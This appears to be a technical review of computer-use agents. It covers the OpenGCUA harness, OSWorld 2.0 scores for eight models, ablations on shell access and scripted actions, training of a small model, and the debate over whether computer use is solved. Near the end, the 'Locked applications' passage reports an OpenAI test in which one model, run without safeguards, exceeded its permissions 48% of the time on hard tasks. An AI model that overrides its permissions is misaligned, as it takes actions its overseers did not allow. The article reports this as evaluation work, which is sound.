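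GPT-6 Astra wrote programs of this kind during the team's tests. One 64-line program updated the status of 29 sales leads and checked that other customer details stayed the same. Another compared an email draft in the window with a saved copy and clicked Send only if the two matched.

A loop can also repeat a mistake or leave out a large part of the job. In a trial on a Mac, Qwen3.8-Max had to answer 125 questions in a workbook. Its loops ran over fixed ranges of rows that covered only 85 questions. The program printed that number, but the model didn't check it and left 40 answers blank. Astra located the questions from the workbook's contents and answered all 125.

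### Eight models on 82 tasks

The team ran each model on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that don't need internet access, once with the screen alone, allowing several actions per step, and once with the full OpenGCUA harness.

| Model | Partial score, screen | Partial score, OpenGCUA | Completed, screen | Completed, OpenGCUA | Steps, screen | Steps, OpenGCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 75.7% | 36.6% | 46.3% | 102 | 34 |
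| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 70.1% | 29.3% | 36.6% | 103 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.1% | 67.0% | 22.0% | 31.7% | 167 | 101 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9% | 64.0% | 17.1% | 28.9% | 128 | 57 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.7% | 59.2% | 15.9% | 22.0% | 160 | 82 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 38.9% | 60.5% | 14.2% | 27.6% | 232 | 86 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6% | 64.9% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 191 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0% | 57.7% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 167 | 85 |

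The mean partial score rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, and the mean share of tasks completed rose from about 20% to 31%. A single model's change in completed tasks could be luck (Astra, for example, went from 30 to 38), but all eight models improved on both measures. Models also took 53% fewer steps on average.

The weakest models gained the most from OpenGCUA. The gap in partial score between the best and worst models shrank from 39 points to 18, and GLM-5.3-Flash with OpenGCUA scored higher than Claude Opus 5 did using only the screen. Working only through clicks evidently kept the weaker models from using some of their knowledge of the work.

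For the strongest models, OpenGCUA's gain over a good existing harness is probably smaller than the table suggests. According to Steel, OpenAI's launch figures for Astra list Opus 5 at 70.2% on the offline tasks, level with its OpenGCUA score and well above the 60.7% it got here by screen. OpenAI gives Astra 72.6%, three points below its OpenGCUA result. OpenAI's runs of both models may have allowed code.

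Cost varies far more than scores do. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 60.5% at about $0.38 per task, and Astra scored 75.7% at about $15.26. Astra produced about 31,000 tokens per task even when it took a third as many steps.

### The shell and the program

The OpenGCUA harness adds several things at once, so *OpenGCUA* also reports what happened when the team added them in turn.

| Model | Screen | Screen and shell commands | One program for both | Full harness |
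|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9% | 57.2% | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0% | 50.9% | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 65.7% | – | 70.1% |

Shell access accounts for most of the improvement in the first three models, adding about 20 points on average. Letting the model write clicks and commands as a single program added another 6.1 points and cut steps by 14.8%. The shell-access setup already allowed scripts with loops, so this second gain must come from mixing screen actions with conditions and checks. Everything else in the harness added one or two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

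Letting the model decide when to see the screen saves money more than it raises scores. With screenshots on request, Qwen3.8-Max could reuse 86.1% of its input from a cache, where tokens are cheaper, compared with 75.6% otherwise. However, it took 63 steps instead of 55.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its developer guide used to focus on a tool for individual mouse and keyboard actions, but for Astra it recommends having the model write short programs. ComActor also uses scripts to control CAD programs, but it uses the screen only for checking.

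### Four jobs on a real Mac

In a benchmark, the agent has the computer to itself, but on someone's own machine the owner may be typing, windows cover each other and logins expire. OpenGCUA's version for real devices therefore prefers to act through the accessibility tree, which lets it operate a window in the background without moving the owner's pointer. It takes over the mouse only as a last resort and after checking with the owner.

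The MAI-UI Team tried it on four jobs: completing the workbook of 125 questions, filling in a four-page visa form from a folder of documents, checking 22 snacks against a list of dietary restrictions, and comparing prices for ten nights split between two Paris hotels.

| Model | Jobs completed | Steps per job | Output tokens per job | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 of 4 | 34.5 | 12,900 | $18.29 |
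| Claude Opus 5 | 3 of 4 | 52.3 | 42,300 | $17.12 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 of 4 | 50.8 | 73,400 | $1.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 4 | 36.0 | 31,900 | $0.66 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 2 of 4 | 67.3 | 75,700 | $0.12 |

Four jobs, run once each, are too few to rank the models by completions, but Qwen3.8-Max wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning per job, 19 times as many as Astra. In an earlier run, it used 2,030 reasoning tokens on a four-line program that took a screenshot. The screenshot showed a login page for the shopping site Taobao, which was in front of the Amazon page the model needed. Astra requested a picture of the Amazon tab directly.

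### Teaching a small model to switch

The eight models in the OSWorld test needed only a prompt to mix clicks and commands. Smaller models tend to need training, and Shi and colleagues built CUA-Universe to provide it.

The OpenGCUA pipeline sends agents to explore 16 desktop programs, and a language model condenses the recorded clicks into reusable operations, such as exporting a 3D scene. The pipeline chains these operations into tasks on real files, and another agent opens the program to check that each task is possible. Kimi K2.5 then attempts the tasks, with hints about which parts to do with commands (repetitive or exact work) and which to do on the screen (anything that depends on layout). On a sample of 320 tasks, the hints raised the share of usable attempts from 44% to 51% and lowered the cost.

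GPT-5.4 graded every attempt, and the team kept the 4,923 that scored at least 0.75 out of 1. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on these attempts for about two days using eight graphics processors.

On 160 new tasks in eight of the programs, OpenGCUA's average score rose from 0.189 to 0.582, higher than the 0.522 of its teacher, Kimi K2.5. Shi and colleagues designed these tasks to need both interfaces, but GPT-5.5 got the best score, 0.768, using only commands, so many of the tasks can't have needed the screen.

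The results on 244 tasks from the original OSWorld are more informative about what the model learned.

| Model | Screen only | Screen and commands |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 23.4% | 40.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% |

Training hardly improved the model's use of the screen. The 16.8-point gain that Shi and colleagues emphasise compares the trained model with and without commands. Commands helped no other model complete more than eight extra tasks out of 244, a much smaller benefit than in the OpenGCUA test. This is probably partly because OSWorld's tasks are short and the agents here had a prepared set of commands for each application instead of a free shell.

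Shi and colleagues also trained a version on only eight of the programs and tested it on the others. It improved by an average of two points in Chrome, GIMP and the three LibreOffice programs, while the version that had also trained on those programs improved by 12. Knowing when to use a command apparently depends a good deal on knowing the particular program. Models trained only on screens have the same limitation.

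*HybridCUA* (2026) reports that giving existing agents commands lowered their OSWorld scores. EvoCUA-32B used commands in only 0.15% of its steps. *HybridCUA* trained a 9-billion-parameter model on runs that used the screen, commands or both, with labels for whether commands offered a clear advantage. The model reached 53.6% on OSWorld, 14.8 points above its base model, but gained only 4.0 points on Windows.

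### Where general models stand in December 2026

The table gives the main OSWorld 2.0 results since June, from Steel's list and the OpenGCUA test, with Claude Opus 4.8's June result for comparison.

| System | Partial score | Tasks completed | Run by | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic | Changed tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenGCUA | 75.7% | 46.3% | MAI-UI Team | Offline tasks only |
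| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI | Offline tasks only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | – | OpenAI | Offline tasks only |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Google | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab | June result |

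The best partial scores have risen by about 20 points in five months, and the share of tasks completed has roughly doubled. The ranking still depends on which measure is used. Sai, an agent from the company behind Agent S2, has a higher partial score than Opus 5 but completes fewer tasks.

Differences of a few points mean little here because the task sets and graders vary. Opus 5 completed 44.3% of tasks on another OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, against 31.4% in Snorkel AI's run. Steel names Muse Spark's 32.0% as the best completion rate it tracks, although its entry for Fable 5.1 shows 41.7%. Its list doesn't yet include the November models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better computer use at lower cost.

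Fable 5.2 also has a score on a different kind of benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how often the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The index ignores how the agent did the work, so it measures finished jobs more than skill with an interface. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and notes that these newer models also ran in stronger harnesses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

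A general model can therefore now match a professional on about two in five such projects. A year earlier it was one in forty.

### The argument over whether computer use is solved

OpenAI calls Astra the world's best computer-use model. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra works through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). The speed claim has some support, since Astra took 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task in OpenAI's simulation, less than half the median time for a skilled person. In December, Artificial Analysis declared browser-based office work solved after three models scored 98%.

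Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argued the opposite in July. It cited completion rates of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, and judged that people could more easily do the work themselves. Its deeper objection is that agents mostly avoid the interface, using huge amounts of reasoning to find ways around clicking, and that what they learn doesn't carry over to real graphical work. It called larger models and more tokens a dead end.

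Completion rates have roughly doubled since then, so the dead end has not appeared so far. Steelman Labs was right that agents avoid the interface, and the OpenGCUA results show how much they gain by doing so. Someone who wants 29 sales leads updated has no reason to care whether the agent clicked. Avoiding the interface becomes a flaw when a job can only be done through the screen, because a score earned mostly through code is then a poor guide to how well the agent will do.

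The two sides are also measuring different work. Claude Opus 5 completes 83.4% of the short tasks in the original OSWorld but only 31.4% of OSWorld 2.0 in Snorkel AI's run. Faulty grading can't explain the drop. Dong and colleagues audited failures and found that checkers had wrongly rejected 10.7% of them. If the same share held for Astra's OpenGCUA run, its completion rate would rise from 46.3% to only about 52%. "Solved" fairly describes short jobs in ordinary office software, but not jobs that take a person an hour or two, where the best agents still fail about half the time.

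### What code cannot reach

**Canvases.** A program can click on a canvas but can't easily read the result, because the accessibility tree doesn't list the canvas's contents. The sixty-row program couldn't detect the warning, so it would have to return to the model to check the screen. OpenGCUA's prompt tells models to check the screen after five to ten unverified clicks, which removes most of a loop's advantage. Some applications provide a way to avoid the canvas, such as FreeCAD's Python console. Otherwise, the agent still has to draw with the mouse.

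**Locked applications.** Many phone apps and some desktop programs can't be controlled by commands or scripts, and they keep their data where other programs can't read it. Logins and permissions can also stop an agent, and on a real Mac, OpenGCUA has to ask the owner to handle them.

A model that programs well may also get around restrictions it should respect. OpenAI tested whether models given a hard or impossible task would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the released product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

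**Visual judgment.** In one OSWorld 2.0 task, Astra had to find the photo of Hong Kong among several numbered pictures, choose suitable overlays of rain and snow, and set the results as backgrounds for two slides. Astra used code for the exact work, which included building the images at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, setting the transparency to 40%, and confirming that 64 other parts of the presentation file hadn't changed. Code also arranged the candidate pictures on one sheet, but the model had to look at the sheet to recognise the city, and no check in the program could determine whether the snow looked like snow.
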